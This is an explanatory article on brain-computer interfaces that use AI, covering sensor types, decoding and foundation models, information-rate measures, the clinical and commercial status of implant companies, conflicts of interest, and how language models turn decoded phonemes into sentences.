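# Brain-computer interfaces that connect AI systems to human minds, and the honesty and safety they call for

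## What is a brain-computer interface, and where does AI come into it?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity to control a machine, stimulates the brain to deliver information, or does both. Jacques Vidal coined the term in 1973. Most clinical research since then has tried to restore movement or communication to people who have lost it, for instance through a stroke, a spinal injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for doctors, uses a definition that also requires the device to work in nearly real time, which excludes a hospital brain scan that a radiologist reads the next day.

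Brain-computer interfaces use AI because brain signals arrive without labels. Nobody can read the word "water" in a voltage trace from the scalp, so a trained model has to connect the trace to the word. In newer systems, AI also drafts the user's sentences, finishes movements or controls when to stimulate. The user sees the output but not how the model derived it from the signal. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025) argues that this leaves users open to manipulation and proposes binding such systems to the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer owes. How far that argument applies depends a good deal on what the devices can do and which tasks the AI performs.

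### What the sensors pick up

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An electrode can pick out a single neuron's spikes only if it sits close by in the brain tissue, which requires surgery. The same electrode also records local field potentials, the slower, summed voltage of the many cells around its tip. The signal blurs with distance. Electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG) record the joint activity of roughly half a million neurons. Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) record a signal that bone and skin have weakened and smeared. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of implanted sensors at about 100 times that of scalp EEG. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's tiny magnetic fields from outside the head, but the equipment is bulky and expensive.

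Other methods measure changes in blood instead of voltage, because active neurons draw extra blood within seconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a scanner to detect changes in blood oxygen. Functional ultrasound sends very fast sound pulses into the tissue to detect changes in blood volume. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, gives a resolution of about 0.1 mm for ultrasound, much finer than fMRI. However, the change in blood still lags behind the neurons' activity by a second or two.

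| Method | Where the sensor sits | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex | In the brain tissue | Single neurons | Milliseconds |
| ECoG | On the brain, under the skull | High, but no single neurons | Milliseconds |
| EEG | On the scalp | One to a few centimetres | Milliseconds |
| MEG | Around the head | About 5 mm | Milliseconds |
| fMRI | Scanner around the body | About 1 mm | 3–6 seconds |
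| Functional ultrasound | Usually over a window in the skull | About 0.1 mm | 1–2 seconds |

Surgically implanting electrodes improves signal quality, but it risks infection and tissue damage, and the electrodes can degrade over the years. Implants also cover little of the brain. One array samples a patch of cortex about 4 mm by 4 mm, according to *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface*, while fMRI covers the whole brain. But the fMRI interfaces that the same paper cites managed only about one character a minute, compared with up to 62 words a minute for implanted arrays.

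Ultrasound may be a useful middle option, though it is too early to tell. Most of the evidence that it can decode intended movements comes from monkeys. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports one recording of movement-related signals from a patient who already had a skull implant that lets ultrasound through. Nobody has yet recorded such signals through an intact adult skull well enough for large BCI studies.

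People often discuss muscle-signal wristbands together with BCIs, but the two need separate treatment. When a person moves a finger, the brain sends a command down the spinal cord to the forearm muscles, and electrodes on the skin of the wrist detect the muscles' electrical response. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, describe such a band from Meta. They trained its decoders on between 162 and 6,627 people, depending on the task. Without personal calibration, new users then wrote at a median of 20.9 words a minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen.

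Meta's white paper *Human-Computer Input via a Wrist-Based sEMG Wearable* (2025) stresses that the band cannot observe brain activity or write anything to the brain. Meta has a commercial reason to make this distinction, but the physiology supports it. The band registers only commands that have already reached a muscle, so it falls outside the definition of a BCI. It can detect the faint muscle signals that some people with paralysed hands still produce, but a person whose muscles receive no signal at all could not use it.

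### From signal to action

Suppose a woman who cannot move or speak after a stroke wants a glass of water. She wears an EEG cap and watches letters flash in turn on a screen. The cap records voltages from her scalp, a step called acquisition. Filters then clean the signal by removing artefacts from eye blinks, muscle twitches and electrical interference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* that an artefact that survives cleaning can trigger a command the user never gave.

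Feature extraction then reduces the cleaned recording to the few quantities that carry information about her intention. In this speller the feature is the P300, a small positive swing in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a rare event that the person has been waiting for. The swing appears when the W flashes and she is waiting for it. If the device used imagined movement instead, the feature would be the mu rhythm, an oscillation of 8 to 12 cycles a second over the brain's movement areas. This rhythm weakens on the side of the brain opposite the hand when a person moves that hand or only imagines moving it.

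Decoding turns the features into a choice. The decoder is a model that researchers have fitted to earlier recordings in which they knew what the user intended, and it gives each letter a score. The action here is the letter W appearing on the screen, but it could also be a cursor movement or a turn of a wheelchair. The screen gives her feedback, so she can go on to the A if she sees the W, or correct the mistake if she sees an M. Over many rounds she can learn to produce clearer signals. A wrong action can also evoke an error-related potential in her brain within half a second, which some systems use to improve their accuracy.

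Chen and colleagues report that 15 to 30 percent of users never gain reliable control of a brain-computer interface, even after long training. Brain signals also drift, so a decoder that works well at first may need refitting within days. A decoder fitted to one person generally works badly for another.

### Brain foundation models

A newer kind of decoder, called a brain foundation model, is meant to avoid the need to train from scratch for each user. Developers pre-train a large model on many people's brain recordings, then adapt it to a particular user or task. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes the pre-training as self-supervised, which means that the correct answers used in training come from the recordings themselves, so nobody has to label them.

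In the most common form of pre-training, developers cut a recording into short patches and hide some of them. The network predicts the hidden patches from the rest, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters based on the error, repeating this over thousands of hours of recordings. BrainWave, one of the larger models, used more than 40,000 hours. *CABrain* (2026) distinguishes this reconstruction from autoregressive training, in which the model predicts what comes next, and from contrastive training, in which it learns to tell related stretches of signal from unrelated ones. After pre-training, developers use a comparatively small set of labelled recordings to fit the model to a specific task.

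Much of an EEG trace is noise, so a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of it may mostly learn to reproduce noise. *EEG-JEPA* (2026) tests an alternative in which the model predicts an internal summary of the hidden part instead of its raw voltages. A second network computes that summary from the full recording. With the same data and training time, average accuracy over 14 tasks rose from 40.49% to 50.42%. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and 50% accuracy is still too low to rely on for controlling a wheelchair.

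Evidence on how well these models carry over to new people is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe strong performance on new tasks with little or no extra training, but later and broader studies are less encouraging. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-FM-Compass*, surveyed 55 EEG foundation models and tested 12 of them on 13 datasets under the same rules. Small specialist models trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks, and larger foundation models did not reliably outperform smaller ones. *Systematic review of self-supervised foundation models for brain network representation using electroencephalography* (2026), which covers work up to July 2025, concludes that the models still need substantial adaptation after pre-training.

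By contrast, Kaifosh and Reardon found that the wristband's errors fell steadily as they added people to the training data. This may be mostly because muscle signals are much cleaner than scalp EEG. A foundation model might shorten calibration for the woman with the speller, but she can't yet count on it to replace calibration.

### How much gets through

The usual measure of an interface's capacity is the information transfer rate, the number of bits a user can convey each second or minute, errors included. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues gave the standard formula for the bits in one selection:

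B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

N is the number of options and P is the probability that the decoder picks the right one. With 26 letters, a perfect choice would carry log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits. The other two terms subtract the information lost to errors. At 90% accuracy, they are 0.9 × log₂ 0.9, or about −0.14, and 0.1 × log₂(0.1/25), or about −0.80, which leaves about 3.77 bits per selection. At ten selections a minute, the woman conveys 37.7 bits a minute, or about 0.63 bits a second. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies the same formula to a system with ten targets and four seconds per choice, and gets a similarly low ceiling of 0.83 bits a second even with perfect accuracy.

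The formula relies on assumptions that don't hold for real users. It treats all options as equally likely, but English has far more E's than Z's, and a predictable letter carries less information. It also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. If the decoder's mistakes are mostly confusions between a few similar letters, the true rate can be higher than the formula gives, because a wrong letter still gives some information about the right one. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* notes that these assumptions let researchers calculate the rate from very little data.

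Wolpaw's formula doesn't include the work of fixing mistakes either. *World's fastest brain-computer interface* therefore also counts correct letters per minute and subtracts one for each wrong letter, since deleting it takes a backspace. For the woman at 90% accuracy, that gives eight letters a minute. At 50% it gives zero, because she would delete letters as fast as she added them, yet Wolpaw's formula would still give 1.38 bits per selection.

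Vocabulary causes a further distortion, the one that matters most when comparing devices. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) accounts for it by multiplying the information a decoder conveys about the words in its vocabulary by the chance that the vocabulary includes the user's intended word. If a user is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words, a decoder that covers only 50 of them but always decodes those correctly scores 0.28 bits a word, while one that covers all 1,000 and is right half the time scores 3.98.

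Measured this way against everyday spoken English, a 2021 implant with a 50-word vocabulary conveyed 4.7% of the available information, and a 2024 implant with a 125,000-word vocabulary conveyed 93.7%. The non-invasive decoders in the comparison conveyed between 0.3% and 3.6%. These figures are estimates from published accuracy scores, and the non-invasive systems decoded words people were hearing rather than words they wanted to say, but the gap is too wide for either caveat to explain.

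### Four roles for AI

Designers want AI to do more than decode because 0.63 bits a second is slow. In the simplest case, though, the AI only decodes. The woman spells WATER at one letter every six seconds, and with 90% accuracy on each letter she has a 59% chance of getting all five right the first time. The process is somewhat unreliable, but every letter on the screen is decoded from her brain signals, and if the screen shows "WATEB" she can see that something went wrong.

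A language model can speed this up. Such a model assigns probabilities to word sequences, and larger ones also write text. After "WA", it could offer her four complete sentences, including "Could I have some water, please?" and "I want to watch television." She could then finish the message with one more selection. But a choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, so most of the sentence would come from the model.

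The usual measure doesn't account for this, so *ChatBCI* (2024), which describes an EEG speller with a language model inside, adds a term for the average number of characters each selection produces. The drafter can also make errors harder to notice, since a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is easier to miss than a misspelling. Chen and colleagues treat checking for such errors as a real burden on users, because correcting one may take several rounds over the same narrow channel. Most of the recent progress has been in combining decoders and language models to turn attempted speech into sentences.

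A partner in movement, or an agent acting for the user, carries out the request, which can save the user a lot of effort. In *Assisting drinking with an affordable BCI-controlled wearable robot and electrical stimulation*, five healthy volunteers drank from a glass using an EEG headset and a robotic arm brace. The researchers split the drink into eleven phases, each of which the volunteer started by imagining a movement and ended by clenching the jaw. One drink took 127 seconds on average. An implant can make the task possible with fewer steps. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review, lists a 2012 experiment in which a woman paralysed by a brainstem stroke drank coffee with a robotic arm in four of six attempts.

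*Visual Sensor Fusion Based Autonomous Robotic System for Assistive Drinking* describes a robot that uses visual sensors to bring a drink to people who cannot move their arms or legs. With such a robot, the thirsty woman might only need to answer "yes". A software agent (an AI system that plans steps and uses other programs) could also message her carer, or reorder bottled water when the supply runs low. Some agents act without any command. Chen and colleagues describe NeuroChat, an AI tutor that estimates from EEG how engaged a student is and adjusts the difficulty of the material accordingly.

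A stimulation controller works in the other direction. As the robot's fingers close on the glass, the controller could choose the timing and strength of electrical pulses to the brain so that the woman feels the grip. According to an NDTV explainer on the industry, doctors have for decades treated the tremor of Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, which delivers steady pulses from an implant. AI adds a closed loop, in which the device measures brain activity and adjusts what it does to the brain in response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to two sleep headbands already on sale, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, which monitor EEG and play sounds intended to change it.

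One device can combine several of these roles, and the woman may not be able to tell which of them produced the glass of water in front of her. Faithfulness is the degree to which a decoded message or action matches what the user meant. If she wanted tea, a request for water is unfaithful, however polite it is. Truthfulness means that the system's own statements, such as an on-screen notice that she selected a sentence herself, are true. Honesty means, roughly, that a system says what it has reason to believe and does not try to create false beliefs, so an honest system can still be wrong about what she wanted.

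## Who is connecting AI systems to brains, and how far have they got?

As of December 2026, paralysed Americans can get a brain implant to control a computer only by joining a clinical trial. Neuralink, Synchron, Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience have all tested electrodes in people, but none has permission to sell a complete implanted BCI in the United States. Companies that want to connect healthy people to AI are much further from a product. Merge Labs, the best-funded newcomer among them, began 2026 with a research plan but no device.

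Announcements in this field use several regulatory terms that are easy to confuse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first lets a developer try an implant in a few people in an early feasibility study. As Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) explains, the FDA then requires a larger study, called a pivotal trial, before it lets anyone sell the device. A breakthrough designation speeds up the review but does not mean that the FDA has found the device safe or effective. 510(k) clearance means that the FDA accepts a product as substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

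| Developer | Where the device sits | What the AI does | People so far | US status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Threads in the cortex | Decodes cursor movements and speech; an AI agent is in testing | More than 30 | Pivotal trial approved | Company reports |
| Synchron | In a blood vessel beside the motor cortex | Decodes simple commands | 10 with the first version, some with the second | Trial of the second version on hold | Journal and conference results |
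| Paradromics | Electrodes in the cortex | Decodes speech | 1 with a long-term implant | Early feasibility study | Company and press reports |
| Precision Neuroscience | On the surface of the brain | Decodes movement signals | Almost 100, with the long-term study still ahead | 510(k) clearance for the electrode array | Company statements |
| Merge Labs | Outside the brain tissue (planned) | Interprets the user's intent (planned) | None announced | Research | Company statements |

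### Neuralink

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016. Its N1 implant replaces a small piece of skull, and a surgical robot threads 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received the implant in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications, reports three implants in 2024 and 21 in total by late January 2026, with trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) puts the company's total at more than 30 by 25 November.

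Musk has forecast much faster growth than Neuralink has achieved. In August 2024, after the second implant, he expected eight more by the end of the year, but Neuralink completed only one. On 31 December 2025 he promised "high-volume production" and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. In the ten months after January 2026, the company's published total grew by roughly ten people. Florian Solzbacher, a co-founder of the rival implant maker Blackrock Neurotech, told The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients* that making tens of thousands of devices would require validated manufacturing processes as well as capacity.

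The November announcement was about LINK, which Neuralink calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI, though Synchron had already called an earlier trial pivotal. LINK will recruit American adults severely paralysed by ALS. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) adds that participants must have little or no use of their hands and a reliable carer, and should expect to take part for about 24 months. Neuralink has not said how many people it plans to recruit. After the trial, it must apply for premarket approval, the FDA's route for the highest-risk devices. unwire.hk cites a US government commission's estimate that this review takes 12 to 18 months. If Neuralink waits for the full 24 months of data, it could not sell the implant before late 2029.

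Neuralink's most impressive figures are for cursor control. Because brain signals drift, participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) describes how the company pre-trained networks on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, most of them without labels. Developers of brain foundation models use the same self-supervised approach. The networks turn the drifting activity into a steadier signal, and some participants then needed only about ten minutes of calibration a week. One experiment reused a decoder from about 20 months earlier. Neuralink wants to eventually pool recordings from many people.

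The same company publication gives a record of 11.32 bits a second for one participant. Neuralink puts an average mouse user at 8 to 10. The best participant in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so these figures don't provide a reliable ranking. Still, several Neuralink participants have reached the mouse range, so one unusually gifted user is unlikely to explain the results.

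Neuralink is also trying out a cursor that jumps straight to a button. The software works out which button the person wants and puts the cursor there at once, instead of decoding the whole path. This could save time, but it also makes the choice depend more on the model's guess.

Neuralink is trying to restore speech in its VOICE trial. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports the company's preliminary result of 28 October, in which one participant reached 75 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a word error rate of 5.8%. Word error rate is the share of words that someone would have to substitute, delete or insert to recover the intended sentence. At 75 words a minute, 5.8% is about four errors a minute.

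Neuralink's figures would be a strong result. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, describes two participants in the university trial BrainGate2 who used equally large vocabularies. One spoke at 62 words a minute, with 23.8% of words wrong. The other, a man with ALS, later averaged an error rate of 2.5% when he copied prompts and 3.7% in conversation. El Español reports that an early version of his system reached about 32 words a minute. Neuralink's system would therefore be faster than the first participant's and closer in accuracy to the second's. However, El Español does not report whether the 5.8% error rate came from copying prompts or from free conversation, which is harder both to decode and to score.

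Two days after the result, Musk wrote that the implant's output would "vastly exceed" the fastest human speech or typing within a few years. Its output is now about half of Neuralink's conversational target of 140 words a minute, according to Génération-NT's *Déjà 21 patients équipés, Neuralink passe à la vitesse supérieure !*. An app called Bloom, which can feed the decoded speech directly into an iPhone call, may be more useful to patients. Neuralink has also tested an optional greeting that tells the other person the caller is using an assistive device.

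Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, converts camera images into electrical pulses and delivers them to the visual cortex so that a blind person sees spots of light. The FDA gave it a breakthrough designation in September 2024. On 3 December 2026, Musk said that the first human implant was coming soon, and zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, guessed that it would happen before the end of the year.

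### Synchron

Synchron's device, the Stentrode, does not require open brain surgery. Doctors guide a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through the jugular vein into a large blood vessel beside the motor cortex, and a lead carries the signals down to electronics in the chest. The procedure took a median of 20 minutes in the company's COMMAND study, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. But the electrodes stay inside the vessel, so they cannot sit next to individual neurons. Participants in COMMAND could point a cursor and click, which is much simpler than decoding speech.

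Outsiders have examined Synchron's safety evidence more closely than Neuralink's. *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices* summarises the Australian SWITCH study, in which four severely paralysed people used the implant at home and were followed for up to a year. COMMAND followed six more people in the United States, and its results were presented at a surgeons' conference. Researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the device in either study, though COMMAND's main measure counted only events in the brain and blood vessels. With only ten people between them, the studies would probably miss a complication that affects one patient in a hundred.

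The second version of Synchron's device has fewer electrodes and connects by Bluetooth. Synchron began testing it in spring 2026 but later stopped because it did not perform as expected in the first volunteers. Infobae, citing an investigation by the magazine *Wired*, reports that two of the five US trial centres the magazine contacted confirmed that they had stopped recruiting. Synchron replied that it chose to stop without an FDA order, and that the fault lay in the lead and not in the implant. It also said that it had found no safety problem and had begun to make the lead in-house. It is cutting jobs and setting up a team in San Diego to work on the improved implant and on another device that goes "beyond the blood vessels".

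Synchron is developing a brain foundation model called Chiral with the chipmaker Nvidia. Ten first-generation users with 16 electrodes each provide a narrow base for such a model, and Synchron cannot quickly add more users while recruitment is on hold. The COMMAND and SWITCH results concern simple commands, so they do not show how well Chiral works.

### Other implants in the United States and China

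Paradromics, founded in 2015, implanted its Connexus device in a trial participant for the first time in June 2026. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant*, drawing on the *New York Times*, describes a 68-year-old woman in Michigan with primary lateral sclerosis, a disease that has left her speech hard to understand. More than 400 electrodes detect brain activity as she tries to speak, and AI turns it into words that a computer reads aloud. She has talked to her grandchildren on the phone. Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon who works on speech implants in San Francisco and had no part in the trial, said the demonstration brought the technology closer to clinical use.

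Paradromics plans to enrol ten people. In an October statement, the company said that the FDA no longer required participants to live within four hours' drive of a trial centre (Paradromics, 2026). Paradromics' *Clinical Study* advertises more than 200 bits a second, which it describes as 10 to 20 times what BrainGate or Neuralink has shown in clinical trials. But the company took those measurements over the ten months after implantation, and its first long-term human participant had had her implant for only about six months by December 2026. The measurements therefore cannot have come from her and don't show how fast she can communicate.

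Precision Neuroscience lays a thin electrode array on the surface of the brain without penetrating the tissue. Precision Neuroscience (2026) reported in July that surgeons had used the array in almost 100 patients. This is the largest number any of these companies gives, but it is not comparable with Neuralink's. Precision has yet to run its long-term implant study, so the total does not mean that 100 people use a BCI in daily life. Its 510(k) clearance covers the array but not the full system. By October the company had raised $250 million in a new funding round, and Precision Neuroscience (2026) announced two executives experienced in getting insurers to pay for implants.

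Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly founded Science Corporation in 2021. Its best-known work is a retinal implant, which concerns the eye more than the brain. Both men are among the twelve inventors on a patent that Neuralink received in November 2026, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The patent describes growing neurons outside the body and laying them on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons, and light would stimulate them. The patent is not evidence that this works in a person.

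China may have moved ahead of the United States in getting implants to patients. Chip.pl ran a headline in October 2026 about a Chinese brain chip entering the country's health-insurance system. If the headline is accurate, some patients could get an implant as ordinary treatment, which none of the US companies above can yet offer. But insurance cover does not show how well the device performs, and China had published little in this field until recently. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of 112 studies from 2000 to 2024, included two from China and 93 from the United States.

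### Failing electrodes and unpublished data

Arbaugh's implant began to fail within weeks as threads slipped out of his brain. Popular Science reports that as many as 870 of the 1,024 electrodes came loose, and he lost much of his control over the cursor. According to Arbaugh, Neuralink was unwilling to operate again, so its engineers changed the software to make better use of the remaining signals. The company said his performance then rose above its original level (Popular Science, *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*). Musk estimated that about 400 electrodes were working in the second participant.

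Neuralink says it has since fixed much of the problem. It reports that the signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants who came after Arbaugh, and that it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device. These claims are encouraging, but the company has a strong interest in people believing them. The software repair also makes cursor speed a poor guide to durability, because a better decoder can raise the speed while the hardware deteriorates. Monthly counts of the working electrodes in each participant would be more informative.

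The speech results raise a similar difficulty, because an outside group would need the recordings, the intended sentences and the sessions that went badly to check the 5.8% error rate. El Español contrasts Neuralink's announcements with the peer-reviewed papers of university teams, and reports that the company did not reply on that point. Paradromics complains that editing can remove delays and poor performance from rivals' pre-recorded demonstrations. The criticism is fair, although Paradromics also used a video to present its first participant.

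University teams publish more, but they test few people. Of the 112 studies in the review, 71 had a single participant. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* covers three participants from a trial that began in 2018, and *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* covers one man with ALS. Readers can inspect the methods in these papers, and the BrainGate trials have accumulated more than 12,000 days of implant data, but too few people have been tested to estimate how likely a device is to work for a new patient.

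### Merge Labs and the consumer plans

All the implants with human users described above serve people with a serious illness or injury, but Merge Labs is aiming for a much wider market. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) lists OpenAI, Bain Capital and the game developer Gabe Newell among the investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge with the Caltech researcher Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman of the non-profit Forest Neurotech, and two managers from another Altman company. He had been writing about a merger of humans and machines since 2017.

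Merge plans to use molecules that connect with neurons, and ultrasound to carry information in and out, because it wants to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. OpenAI will help build scientific foundation models, which could speed up the biology and the engineering. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) also describes "AI operating systems" that would interpret a user's intent from limited, noisy signals. Such an interface would depend on AI from the start, since the model would have to fill in whatever the signal left out.

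Merge itself gives a timescale of decades, and progress elsewhere suggests that this caution is justified. In June 2026 the start-up Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of blood vessels in a living human brain, taken with ultrasound through the skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) includes the software and the data, so others can check the work. But to decode an intention, the device would also have to track changes in blood flow as they happen. Bridge Neurotech is pursuing the same goal with ultrasound chips licensed from another company. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge has raised $13.5 million. For now, healthy people can buy sleep headbands, which are far less capable than the products these companies describe.

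### When an AI company owns part of the interface

Altman leads OpenAI, which sells AI, and sits on the board of Merge Labs, which wants to connect AI to brains. OpenAI has also invested in Merge, though the size of its stake is unknown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. OpenAI says it invested because it expects BCIs to become a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. If that happens, whoever controls the interface will influence which AI people use.

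OpenAI says in its statement that Altman co-founded Merge "in a personal capacity". That separates his role from OpenAI's investment, but he could still influence both sides of a deal between the two companies. OpenAI does not say in the statement who would settle such a conflict, whether Merge's users could choose a competitor's model, or whether OpenAI would have access to their brain data.

Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* reports that Neuralink is testing a prototype agent that runs on Grok, the model from Musk's AI business. A participant thinks "Hey Neuralink", and the agent carries out a task. This could greatly help someone who cannot use her hands or voice. But it also creates a conflict of interest, because Musk has a financial interest in Grok and his implant company controls which assistant responds to her. If a rival's assistant were more accurate or kept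 less of her data, she might never find out. Neither Business Today nor El Español reports any comment from Neuralink on the conflict.

An interface maker can also connect its users to other companies' products. Synchron's participants have controlled an Apple headset and Amazon's Alexa assistant. Neither company owns Synchron, though a fund belonging to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has invested in it.

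## How does AI turn brain activity into sentences?

The implants that produce sentences mostly work from attempted speech. The user tries to say something, even if nothing intelligible comes out, and electrodes record the commands that would normally move the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. Some laboratories are also trying to decode inner speech, the silent voice in a person's head. News reports sometimes confuse the two. For example, a woman named Ann silently tried to mouth sentences from a screen while researchers recorded her brain activity, but Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again* describes them as "decoding her thoughts."

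In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett, Kunz and colleagues tested which brain areas carry signals useful for decoding speech. They implanted four electrode arrays in T12, a woman with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. Two went into area 6v, which helps control the mouth and face, and two into part of Broca's area, traditionally linked to speech production. Using one second of activity from 6v, a simple classifier distinguished 33 mouth and face movements with 92% accuracy and 50 words with 94%. Its accuracy stayed below 12% with activity from Broca's area, so the team used only 6v for the speech decoder. Activity in 6v still reflected how the mouth forms each sound, years after T12 had lost the ability to speak clearly.

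### From voltages to phonemes

T15, a man with ALS in the BrainGate2 trial, has one of the most accurate published speech decoders. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes how it works. He has 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex. Every 20 milliseconds, software computes 512 numbers, two for each electrode. The first is how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly counts spikes from nearby neurons. The second is how much power the signal had in the frequency range of spikes.

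A neural network takes in these numbers and, every 80 milliseconds, outputs a probability for each of 39 phonemes (the sounds that make up English words), for silence, and for a "blank" that stands for no new output. It might give K a probability of 0.6 and T 0.2, and split the remaining 0.2 among the other options.

Training the network is difficult because T15 cannot speak clearly, so the researchers know which sentence was on the screen but not exactly when he attempted each sound. They use a method called connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of every possible timing that would produce the right phonemes in the right order, then adjusts the network to raise the total.

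Because brain signals drift, the network learns a small correction for each day and keeps training in the background while T15 talks. The software holds back about a third of the new sentences as a test and saves an update only if it improves accuracy on them.

### Water or walker?

The stream of phonemes contains many errors, especially confusions between sounds that the mouth forms in similar ways. A program therefore looks for words that fit, using beam search, which extends many possible sentences at once and keeps only those with the best scores. T15's system allows only words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a simple language model scores each possible sentence by how often its short runs of words occur in English. The current best guess appears on the screen as he speaks. When he finishes, the system repeats the search more thoroughly, and a large language model rescores the leading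 candidates.

The rule for combining the two kinds of evidence comes from speech recognition:

P(sentence | signals) ∝ p(signals | sentence) × p(sentence)^λ

The first factor on the right measures how well a sentence fits the recorded brain activity, and the second measures how likely the sentence is in English, regardless of that activity. The exponent λ sets the weight of the language model. At λ = 1 the rule is Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and at λ = 0 the language model has no effect. Developers choose λ by trying different values on recordings whose sentences they already know, because the two models' probabilities are only estimates and one model may be more overconfident than the other.

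Suppose a man who cannot speak, and who uses a walker, tries to ask for something. The search has narrowed the sentence to "Bring me my water" or "Bring me my walker". In American English, the last words differ in one phoneme, T or K. The brain signals favour "walker" by 3 to 1, but the language model favours "water" by 20 to 1 because people ask for water far more often.

With λ = 1, the odds for "water" are 20/3, or about 6.7 to 1, so the system gives "water" a probability of 0.87 and prints it. With λ = 0.3, the language model's 20 to 1 odds for "water" shrink to 20^0.3, or about 2.5 to 1. That is less than the signals' 3 to 1 odds for "walker", so the system gives "walker" a probability of 0.55 and prints that instead. The choice switches between the two words where 20^λ = 3, at λ = ln 3 / ln 20, or about 0.37.

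No value of λ suits every request. When the man is thirsty, a high λ corrects a misread consonant, but when he wants to get up, it overrides a word the network decoded correctly, and the sentence on the screen looks just as good. Lowering λ would protect unusual requests but let through more errors in ordinary ones, and most requests are ordinary. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) tested several ways of rescoring candidate sentences and found that the language model's score alone was not enough. The largest gains came from combining each sentence's fit to the decoded phonemes with its plausibility as English.

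### How much the language model contributes

Before the language model was applied, Willett and colleagues' network got 19.7% of T12's phonemes wrong. If such errors fell independently, a four-phoneme word like "water" would come out intact only about 42% of the time. With the language model, 76% of the words were right. The team later applied a better language model to the same recordings and cut the word error rate from 23.8% to 17.4% without any change in the phonemes.

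The size of the vocabulary can matter as much as the language model. When T12 attempted sentences built from only 50 words, the network identified phonemes slightly less accurately, getting 21.4% wrong. But the word error rate was 9.1%, because a garbled word had few possible matches. Most of this advantage disappeared once the vocabulary reached about 1,000 words.

In *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity from Ann, who had lost her speech to a brainstem stroke 18 years earlier. Their network alone got a median of 29.4% of phonemes wrong. The vocabulary limit and the language model lowered this to 18.5%, removing more than a third of the errors, though the researchers credit the network with most of the system's performance. Language models helped even more with an earlier implant, described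 by Moses (2021). The signals alone identified 47.1% of the words the participant attempted from a list of 50, while the full system had a word error rate of 25.6%.

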